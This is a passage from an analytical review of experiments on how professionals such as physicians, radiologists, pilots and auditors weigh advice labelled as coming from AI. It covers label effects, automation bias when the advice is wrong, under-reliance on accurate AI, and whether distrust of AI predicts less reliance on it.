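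This affected treatment. Physicians who had meant to prescribe antibiotics and then saw a negative dipstick result did not prescribe them in about 40% of cases. The figure was 15 percentage points lower when the negative result came from the AI. The source of a positive result made no clear difference to prescribing.

The label shifted physicians' decisions toward aversion to AI, but the experiment compared AI with a dipstick test, not with human advice. Physicians learn in training that a negative dipstick helps to rule out an infection, and they have seen it work. They might have been similarly cautious about a new chemical test with the same stated accuracy and no AI. The experiment did not include one, so it can't show whether they were reacting to AI or to something unfamiliar.

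The two sources also drew on different information. A dipstick result is new evidence about the patient's urine. The AI prediction drew partly on medical history, and the physicians had already read some of that history, including other illnesses and current prescriptions, before making their first estimate. A physician who thinks the prediction partly reflects what she already knows has good reason to adjust her estimate less, even if the AI is as accurate overall as the dipstick. Huang and colleagues argue that an ideal reasoner would respond identically to both, but that holds only if each result adds equally to what the physician already knows. The overlap was probably small, since the AI had access to much more information than the physicians did, and it seems unlikely to explain why a third of them set the AI aside.

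Many of the physicians' comments concerned trust. One wrote "I don't trust AI yet", and another called the tool "a computer program based on data and not clinical practice". Physicians who made such comments were less likely to use the AI's results, while those who mentioned its accuracy or access to more data were more likely to. The physicians wrote their comments after judging the six patients, so some may have been explaining what they had already done. Clinics with more e-mail consultations had somewhat more physicians who used the AI, but a physician's familiarity with generative AI made no clear difference.

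The physicians were cautious about the AI, but they still counted some of the same evidence twice. In a later part of the experiment, they saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. Some of them read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, which makes the dipstick largely redundant. They changed their estimates as much as physicians who read that the two results were independent, although by Bayes' rule they should have moved 7.3 points less. Physicians prescribed antibiotics in about 8% of the comparable mild cases when they saw only a positive AI result, and in roughly twice that share when they also saw the redundant dipstick result.

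### An algorithm compared with a human adviser

Outside medicine, several experiments compare an algorithm with a person more directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

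Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, a difference well within chance. The adviser's record had a much larger effect. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it had not. (The paper's summary tables put the overall rate at 14%, about twice as high as the rates in the text, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

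These rates include cases in which the adviser agreed with the cadet, who then had little reason to change anything. They therefore understate the influence of advice that differed from the cadet's own judgment, and they make a label effect harder to detect.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. The public changed their answers more often than the cadets, in 12.1% of cases with AI advice and 11.1% with human advice. The difference between AI and human advice was again not statistically clear. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, members of the public followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets better at judging when to rely on it.

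A simpler possible explanation for the gap between the cadets and the public is that the cadets were more skilled. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%. The task had only two possible answers, so most of the public were close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has no good reason to keep an answer when an adviser disagrees. Many of their errors would then not be over-reliance in the strict sense. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. The public also took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become far more familiar. Neither problem affects the comparison between labels, because advisers were assigned at random within each group.

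More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among the public many more agreed than disagreed. Despite their doubts about AI in general, the cadets were about as willing to follow this algorithm as the analyst, perhaps because they were told directly how well it had been tested.

Researchers in the Netherlands tested for the same kind of effect in public-sector decisions. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and they were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. Another experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow the prediction when it was unfavourable and the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, there was no clear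 difference between algorithm and expert. The researchers then repeated the design with civil servants, shortly after a national scandal over discrimination and the use of an algorithm in childcare benefits. The civil servants did not defer more to the algorithm either, and they showed no selective adherence. The scandal may have made them more cautious, or the earlier finding may not extend to professionals.

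Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuitive judgement. Adding explanations did not increase their trust. The study used only AI recommendations, so the officers may well treat a colleague's advice the same way. If they do, a person's prior opinion could matter much more than the label, and an AI error that agrees with the expert's first impression would be especially hard to catch.

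Logg and colleagues, who found algorithm appreciation among lay people, also tested national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. They also discounted advice from other people, so they were reluctant to take advice in general rather than averse to algorithms in particular, like the hypothetical teachers who resist a colleague's mark as firmly as an AI's.

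Auditors did treat AI differently. Commerford and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted a company's estimate of a figure in its accounts. Some learned that the evidence came from their firm's AI system, and others that it came from a human specialist. Those who received it from the AI proposed smaller corrections to the company's figure, and the effect was stronger when the company had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

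### Why the label effects point in different directions

The table shows these results alongside those for the Greek teachers. A dash marks experiments whose main comparison between labels was of decisions, not ratings.

| Who took part | What the AI label was compared with | Was the advice wrong? | Effect of the AI label on ratings | Effect of the AI label on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138 radiologists (2021) | Experienced radiologist | In two of eight cases | About half a point lower | None detected |
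| 127 internal and emergency physicians (2021) | Experienced radiologist | In two of eight cases | None detected | None detected |
| 223 physicians (2023) | Experienced radiologist | Never | None detected | More agreement with correct advice |
| 372 Danish physicians | Dipstick test | No true diagnosis existed | — | Estimates moved 41% less |
| 236 West Point cadets | Human analyst | At random | — | None detected |
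| Dutch civil servants | Human expert | It contradicted other evidence | — | None detected |
| National security professionals | Other people | Following it more would have improved accuracy | — | None detected |
| Auditors | Human specialist | It contradicted the company's estimate | — | Smaller corrections |
| 1,339 Greek teachers | Colleague | Always | AI rated less able | More of a harsh error left in place; unclear for lenient errors |

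The "none detected" experiments vary widely in size, and some could have missed an effect as large as the one among the Greek teachers. Still, the positive and negative results are too far apart for the label to have the same effect everywhere.

One obvious reason is what the AI was compared with. People also discount advice from other people, so if they discount an AI's advice equally, comparing the two shows no label effect. Physicians took the dipstick result at full value, which left more room for the AI's advice to count for less. If Huang and colleagues had compared their tool with a colleague's guess, the 41% difference might have shrunk or disappeared. None of these experiments attributed the same advice to an AI, a person and a familiar test, so this explanation remains untested.

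People may also treat the label as a clue to the adviser's quality, and the experiments differ in how much other information about quality they gave participants. The X-ray experiments described both advisers as equal to experts. The West Point experiment varied the adviser's record separately from the label, and the record changed the cadets' behaviour by 3.9 points while the label changed it by 0.4. This suggests that the label matters less when people have better information about the adviser. The Danish result is a reason for caution, since physicians had exact accuracy figures for the AI and many still ignored its advice.

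The direction of the advice matters in at least some settings. Danish physicians who used the AI gave its positive results full weight and its negative results too little. Huang and colleagues think it more likely that physicians have learned a rule for negative dipsticks but have none for the AI than that they feared missing an infection. The physicians' estimates moved by almost the same amount in both directions, which fear would not predict. The evidence that the Greek teachers treated harsh and lenient errors differently is weak, and any such difference may have a quite different cause. A general theory of direction would have to predict which kind of AI advice people will accept in a new task.

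The experiments also differ in what happens if the expert does nothing. The Greek teachers began with a suggested mark, and doing nothing meant keeping it. The Danish physicians began with their own estimate, and the auditors with the company's. In all three experiments, people who were told the advice came from an AI stayed closer to the figure they started with. The 2023 X-ray experiment fits this pattern too, since doctors started with a proposed diagnosis and accepted it more often when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Perhaps a human adviser pushes people more strongly than an AI does to move from their starting point, whether by adopting the adviser's view or by arguing with it. This would explain how the same label can lead to over-reliance in a school and under-reliance in a clinic.

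This is only a conjecture, and it does not explain why cadets, civil servants and the teachers' lenient marks showed no effect. Researchers could easily test it by giving everyone the same AI or human advice and randomly deciding whether they see the advice before or after making their own judgement.

The effect of professional norms is harder to test because the country, the task and what the AI was compared with all changed along with the profession. Auditors may have to defend a correction to an unhappy client, and "our specialist disagrees with you" is probably easier to defend than a model's output. That would explain why they gave the AI's evidence less weight. Liability could have a similar effect on doctors, but none of the Danish physicians mentioned it, possibly because malpractice suits are very rare in Denmark. West Point teaches its cadets to match their confidence to a system's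 record, and they appeared to do so. All of these explanations are plausible. Telling some auditors, chosen at random, that they will have to justify their decision to the client, and telling the others that they will not, would be a better test than studying another profession.

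## Experiments that give experts wrong AI advice

Wrong advice can make experts much less accurate even when labeling it as AI advice makes no clear difference. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, for example, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. Researchers measure this effect by comparing experts' accuracy with wrong AI advice to their accuracy with right advice or none.

To measure the harm from wrong advice, an experiment has to compare experts' accuracy with that advice to their accuracy alone. Suppose a group of radiologists diagnoses 70% of cases correctly alone, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Comparing wrong advice with right advice would show a 35-point difference, but 15 of those points come from the benefit of right advice.

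Neither comparison shows whether the same advice from a colleague would do as much harm.

### A false fire warning in the cockpit

Psychologists ran experiments of this kind long before hospitals used AI. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly scenarios in which they could miss something the automation failed to report or act on something it reported wrongly.

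Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes what appears to be the same experiment. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers had programmed the crew-alert system to announce an engine fire when there was none. Before the flights, they reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

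The system was a programmed warning, not AI in the current sense. Pilots don't shut down healthy engines for no reason, so the message almost certainly caused the shutdowns. It is less clear why the pilots acted on it. An engine fire can destroy an aircraft, so some may have preferred to risk a needless shutdown rather than delay. Aviation Today suggests that self-doubt is another possible reason. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong.

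The magazine contrasts the shutdowns with the pilots' answers to a post-flight questionnaire. Even if the pilots wrote that a warning message alone does not justify shutting down an engine, this would show only that they knew they should check a warning, not that they distrusted the warning system. They may also have believed they had checked. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A pilot who wrongly remembers a second fire indicator can sincerely say she would never act on the message alone.

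The researchers also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this had no clear effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms and chest X-rays

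In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI (Radiological Society of North America's summary, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*). The researchers had simulated the AI, and its suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

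Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that each group put in the right category:

| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, did much better than the others when it was wrong, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time.

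Sánchez cautions against applying these figures to real screening. Because the system was simulated, the experiment shows how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from an AI. The errors a researcher plants may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system. The suggestions were also wrong for 30% of the main set, a far higher rate than in systems in clinical use. This raises the total number of mistakes, but it does not obviously raise the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists accept and, if anything, gives them more reason to be suspicious.

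The ten correct suggestions at the start probably had the opposite effect, since the researchers included them to make the system credible. A radiologist who has agreed with ten suggestions may reasonably wonder whether she is mistaken when the next one seems odd. The readings also had no consequences for any patient.

The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so the differences in the table do not show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have alone. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues did collect unaided readings for *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023). Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times between September 2020 and January 2022, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the patients had lung cancer. For each X-ray, the radiologists said whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

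The six radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the others, each X-ray came with the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from a different AI program each time. One of the researchers had chosen these labels and made them wrong for 12 X-rays, marking four with cancer "Normal" and eight without cancer "Abnormal". The analysis covers five of the radiologists, because the sixth did not fully believe the cover story.

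| Session | Missed cancers, when the AI result was wrongly "Normal" | Needless scans, when it was wrongly "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's record | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around any suspicious area | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The missed cancers count as over-reliance even in the strict sense, because the radiologists almost never missed the same cancers without AI. The needless scans only partly reflect over-reliance, because the radiologists wanted scans for half of those patients before AI was involved, and the AI result made them want scans for more of them.

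These percentages rest on very few readings. Five radiologists judging four cancers make 20 readings per session, so a rate of 33% means six or seven missed cancers. (The figures come from a statistical model and don't correspond to whole numbers of readings.)

Bernstein and colleagues expected radiologists to follow the AI more if its result would stay in the patient's record, because a doctor who overrules a recorded result and turns out to be wrong has left evidence for a lawsuit. Needless scans were more common when the result stayed in the record, but the difference was only about two readings out of 40. For missed cancers, the difference was about one reading out of 20 and could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, a radiologist may follow an AI result she doubts because agreeing is safer. Self-protection could explain only part of the problem, since about four-fifths of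 the increase in errors remained when the radiologists thought the result would be deleted. They also knew they faced no real legal risk in the experiment, so the effect could be stronger in a hospital.

The session without AI always came first and the session with the boxes always last, so practice and memory may have affected the comparison. The experimenter also read each AI result aloud over a video call and then listened to the radiologist's answer, so some of the pressure to agree may have come from the experimenter. All six participants are also co-authors of the paper, although the researchers hid the study's purpose from them until the end.

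Experts can also miss something because a system fails to mark it. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues in which readers looked for breast cancer with or without detection software. When the software missed a cancer, 21% of readings made with the software caught it, compared with 46% of readings by a separate group without the software. Sánchez describes a later eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Of the cancers the AI missed, they caught a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when working with the AI. Anchoring explains these results less naturally, because a missing mark gives the reader no suggested answer to adopt. The reader may take the missing mark as reassurance, or search unmarked areas less thoroughly.

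### When doctors see the results or can ignore the AI

In practice, doctors may discover that advice was bad by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors this opportunity in two experiments, published in July as *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They recruited people online who said they worked as doctors, and analysed data from 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second.

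The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still in development. The disease, the drug and the AI were fictitious. The AI classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both categories. In the first experiment, patients in each category had a 70% chance of recovery with the drug and a 20% chance without it. In the second, they had a 70% chance either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each category from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues define the correct rating as the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

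| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Barely sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Second experiment: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about ten fewer patients in the "barely sensitive" category, so about five fewer of them recovered.

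Some of the doctors may have understood "effectiveness" as the share of treated patients who recover. That share was 70% in every case, close to the doctors' ratings for the "highly sensitive" patients. But that interpretation doesn't explain why they rated the drug about 20 points lower for the other patients.

In the first experiment, the doctors' decisions could have produced this difference. They gave an effective drug to fewer "barely sensitive" patients, so fewer of those patients recovered (about 48%, compared with 65% of the "highly sensitive" ones). The results therefore seemed to confirm the classification the doctors had followed. The doctors also left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug.

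The doctors' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse. Patients in both categories recovered at the same rate whether or not the doctors treated them, and the doctors left about 19 of the 30 "barely sensitive" patients untreated. They could have noticed that these untreated patients recovered as often as the ones they treated.

It isn't clear that the AI was responsible, because no group treated patients without a classification or with one from a human expert. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, without describing the classification as AI-based. Doctors who held more positive views of AI, or considered this AI more reliable, were not clearly more likely to follow it when deciding whom to treat. However, the doctors gave these opinions after the task, and on average rated the AI's reliability above the midpoint of the scale.

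The researchers didn't tell the doctors how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, and the disease was invented, so no doctor had prior knowledge of it. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification can be sensible in that situation, but argue that the doctors' ratings of the drug, at least, should have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All of them had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of the participants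 consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered recommendations averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the errors affected only the other three, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. But some physicians may have noticed an error and then distrusted good recommendations too, which would have lowered their scores as well.

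Like the mammogram experiment, this trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so its result includes the benefit physicians lost by not getting right advice, as well as any harm from the wrong advice. Sánchez adds that every participant had taken the training. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians can still make mistakes when the advice is wrong, but not whether the training helped.

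### Radiologists who give AI too little weight

In an August 2026 revision of their radiology paper, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists give AI too little weight, though the findings above might suggest that experts give it too much. They used a real AI, CheXpert, which its developers had trained on more than 224,000 chest X-rays. The 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various abnormalities in past patients, sometimes with the AI's probabilities and sometimes without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used.

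The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since most of the conditions studied have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy modestly.

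To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the same benchmark as the study of Danish physicians, an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule and multiplies her own odds by a factor for the strength of the AI's evidence. Real people may give too much or too little weight to either part, so the model adds a weight to each:

log(new odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(AI factor)

For the ideal reasoner, both weights are 1. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists' weight on their own judgement (*d*) was 0.88 and their weight on the AI (*b*) was 0.26. The second figure depends on the details of the model, and an alternative version gives 0.53, but the weight on the AI was well below the weight on the radiologists' own judgement in all three versions that the researchers tested. (They had not registered this part of the analysis in advance.)

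Someone with these weights can still make an error by following the AI. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 40% chance that a patient has an abnormality, and the AI's prediction is 20 times as likely with the abnormality as without it. The ideal reasoner would raise the estimate to 93%, but the radiologist raises hers only to about 60%. If the patient is in fact healthy, the AI has led her to wrongly think an abnormality is more likely than not, even though she gave its prediction only about a quarter of the weight the ideal reasoner would.

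Even a very good adviser is sometimes wrong, so following a mistaken recommendation does not prove that an expert reasoned poorly. An ideal reasoner would also go wrong in such a case, and by more than the expert. Experiments that look only at wrong advice capture the harm of listening to the AI but miss the harm of ignoring it. An expert who moves partway towards every recommendation will under-rely on the right ones and over-rely on some of the wrong ones.

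The two kinds of study also use the term "automation bias" differently. Agarwal and colleagues define it as giving the AI more weight than one's own information, and call the reverse "automation neglect". By their definition, the radiologist in the example shows neglect, but in the mammogram experiment her answer would have counted as evidence of automation bias.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study became less accurate when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Giving the AI too little weight does not explain this, because someone who underweights good evidence should still improve a little on average. The researchers attribute the drop to a second mistake: radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgement, although both come largely from the same X-ray. The Danish physicians made a similar mistake when they counted a dipstick result that the AI had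 already used.

Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow estimates a 20% chance that her patient has it. The AI then gives 30%, but it may be reacting to the same shadow. If it usually gives a much higher figure when such a shadow is an abnormality, then 30% is evidence against the abnormality, and the ideal reasoner would lower her estimate. A radiologist who overlooks this treats 30% as fresh evidence for the abnormality because it is higher than the usual 10%. With the weights that the researchers estimated, she raises her estimate to about 30%. The real radiologists behaved similarly. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, while the ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

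The weights also varied among radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI than without it. A group can therefore underweight AI on average and still include people who follow it too readily.

The experiments also differed in design. Dratsch and colleagues presented a single suggested category, while Agarwal and colleagues presented probabilities and showed the radiologists 50 example cases first. Agarwal and colleagues also used a real AI, whose mistakes may have been less persuasive than errors planted by researchers.

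The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, even though most of them did not think badly of it. In a survey at the end, only 16% considered it inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. This is the reverse of distrusting AI but following it anyway.

Physicians may underuse language models in the same way. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure whether access helped so little because the physicians rejected good suggestions or because they asked the model the wrong questions.

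### How far expertise protects

Expertise could protect people in two ways. An expert is more likely to know the right answer, and she may also be more willing to overrule a suggestion that contradicts her. The mammogram experiment did not measure these separately, but a simple model gives a rough idea of each. Let *u* be the chance that a radiologist would choose the right category alone, and *a* the chance that she adopts a suggestion that differs from her own choice. Then:

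accuracy with right suggestions = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *a*

accuracy with wrong suggestions = *u* × (1 − *a*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *a*, and either line then gives *u*. The product *u* × *a* is the share of wrong suggestions that lead the radiologist to answer incorrectly when she would otherwise have been right.

| Experience | Adopts a differing suggestion (*a*) | Right when alone (*u*) | Right answers lost to wrong suggestions (*u* × *a*) |
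|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 60% | 49% | 30% |
| Moderately experienced | 57% | 57% | 32% |
| Very experienced | 37% | 72% | 26% |

On these figures, the very experienced radiologists were more accurate alone and less willing to adopt a suggestion they disagreed with. Yet they lost almost as many right answers to wrong suggestions as the beginners did, because they had more to lose. The calculation assumes that radiologists adopt wrong suggestions as readily as right ones, and that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and 27 people in three groups are too few to establish small differences between the groups. Still, the higher accuracy of experienced radiologists under wrong advice does not show that the advice harmed them much less.

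*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that less experienced people, in this case junior trainees and non-specialists, follow wrong advice more often. But experience gives little protection if people don't use what they know, as with the pilots who had five other indicators to check, or if their knowledge doesn't apply. The doctors treating an invented disease behaved like the internet users tested before them, but they couldn't use most of their medical expertise.

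Expertise also does not guarantee that people use good advice well. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted whether the AI would help a radiologist. They cite another study in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. This is plausible, because radiologists need to know when they are likely to be right in order to decide when to overrule the AI.

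## Whether people who distrust AI more follow it less

Most studies that compare each person's opinion of AI with how that person uses its advice find that people with a lower opinion of AI follow it less. How reassuring this is depends on how many of the AI's errors they still accept and how much good advice they reject.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 reviewers the same wrong recommendation. Half of them distrust AI, and 40% of these follow the recommendation. The other half trust AI, and 60% of these follow it:

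| | Follow the wrong advice | Reject it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Trust AI | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

To get the correlation between trusting AI and following the advice, multiply the two counts that fit the pattern (300 who trust and follow, 300 who distrust and reject), subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Each of those totals is 500, so:

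correlation = (300 × 300 − 200 × 200) / (500 × 500) = 0.2

Researchers could cite this result as evidence that distrust protects people, or that people distrust AI and follow it anyway. The distrustful reviewers accepted a third fewer errors than the trusting ones, and a gap this wide among 1,000 people is very unlikely to be chance. Still, 200 reviewers followed the AI despite distrusting it.

The square of the correlation, here 4%, is the share of the variation in behaviour associated with trust. Neither number measures how often people follow wrong advice. The correlation would be about 0.2 whether distrustful people followed 8% of wrong advice and trusting people 22%, or 78% and 92%.

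The example also leaves out right advice. Suppose each reviewer now makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 90 times, and that rejecting its advice means giving the opposite answer. The distrustful follow 70% of the right advice and the trusting 90%, so distrust lowers acceptance by 20 points whether the advice is right or wrong:

| | Wrong advice rejected (out of 10) | Right advice followed (out of 90) | Correct decisions (out of 100) |
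|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust AI | 6 | 63 | 69 |
| Trust AI | 4 | 81 | 85 |

The distrustful reviewer catches two more of the AI's errors but makes 18 more of her own. If the AI were right only half the time, both reviewers would make 65 correct decisions, and the distrustful one would do better only if the AI were right less often than that. But if distrust led her to check the advice and reject more of it only when it was wrong, she would make 87 correct decisions, more than her trusting colleague. Researchers can't distinguish these two kinds of distrust if they count only the AI errors that reviewers accept.

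### The count of ten studies out of eleven

The strongest claim that attitudes predict reliance comes from *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies of clinicians using AI. Each study had at least 30 participants, all health professionals with knowledge relevant to the task. Eleven of the studies assessed participants' attitudes before they used the AI. Jackson and colleagues conclude that in 10 of the 11, these attitudes influenced how readily clinicians accepted the AI's recommendations, and they call this one of their most robust findings.

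The results section of Jackson and colleagues' review supports a smaller number. It lists only four studies in which attitudes made a difference and one in which they did not. For two of the four, the review uses no direct measure of clinicians' attitudes. Those two studies compared how often clinicians accepted advice labelled as coming from an AI and advice labelled as coming from a person. Jackson and colleagues infer a negative attitude from the lower acceptance of the AI's advice, then say that this attitude caused the lower acceptance. This reasoning is circular, and the comparison shows the effect of the label rather than whether clinicians with negative attitudes to AI follow it less.

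The review by Jackson and colleagues apparently also counts the 2021 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues among its 10 supporting studies, since it names a different study as the only one in which attitudes had no effect. But in that experiment, the AI label had no clear effect on diagnoses, and doctors' attitudes towards AI did not predict whether they accepted both wrong diagnoses.

Five of the eleven studies measured clinicians' confidence in their own ability. Jackson and colleagues report that in two of these, less confident clinicians switched to the AI's answer more often, and in another, more confident clinicians followed less of its wrong advice. But self-confidence is not the same as distrust of AI, since a dermatologist can think highly of an AI and still be sure that she has recognised a particular mole.

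That leaves four studies that measured trust in AI (one of them also measured self-confidence). In two, clinicians with less trust agreed with the AI less. In the third, attitudes made no difference, and the review does not describe the fourth's result. Two out of three is some evidence that attitudes predict reliance, but much weaker evidence than ten out of eleven.

None of the eleven studies tested whether attitudes affect performance. Even if all of them had found that distrustful clinicians accept less advice, that would not show whether those clinicians treated their patients better. They might have been catching errors or might have resembled the reviewer who scored 69.

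### Experience may explain part of the link

Clinicians who distrust AI also tend to be more experienced. Of the 45 studies in the review, 34 examined expertise, which they usually defined by years of practice or level of training. The counts below cover those for which Jackson and colleagues report a comparison:

| What the studies compared | Lower among experts | No clear difference | Higher among experts |
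|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI, or how helpful it seemed | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement with the AI's recommendations | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Improvement in performance from using the AI | 6 | 9 | 2 |

(The last row adds up to 17 studies, but the review's discussion section gives the same counts out of 16.)

Two studies also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. If experts both trust AI less and know more, distrust will correlate with catching errors even if it doesn't help anyone catch them. In the worked example, perhaps most of the 500 distrustful reviewers had been in the job for 20 years and followed less wrong advice because they knew the right answer.

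Jackson and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from these counts. They suggest that clinicians' trust as a group may already be about right, because experts have the least to gain from AI and trust it least. They add that individual clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. A group can therefore have a sensible average level of trust while its members trust AI in the wrong cases. The counts also weight small and large studies equally, and "no clear difference" may mean only that a study had too few participants to find one.

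### Dermatologists who rejected most advice

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) is one of the two studies that found a link with trust in AI. Its 223 participants were dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience, most of whom answered an e-mail from the German professional association. Each classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, saw the AI's classification, and then decided again. The researchers had made some of the AI's classifications wrong.

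Küper and colleagues report two percentages that separate good and bad reasons for overruling an AI. Relative AI reliance is how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started with a right answer kept it when the AI disagreed. A person who always ignored the AI would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

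| | Cases | Dermatologist ended with the right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 | 10.0% |
| First answer right, AI wrong | 569 | 487 | 85.6% |

As a group, the dermatologists came close to ignoring it. They resisted most of the AI's errors and nearly all of its useful corrections. Switching gained them 139 right answers and cost them 82, a net gain of 57 in 5,352 decisions, which fits the improvement of about one percentage point that the paper reports. If they had taken the AI's answer every time it disagreed with theirs, they would have gained 815 right answers, or about 15 points. That figure depends on how many errors the researchers planted, but in this experiment excessive caution cost far more than excessive trust. (The paper gives the effect size of the one-point improvement as d = 4.5, which would be enormous. Its own test statistic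 implies about 0.2.)

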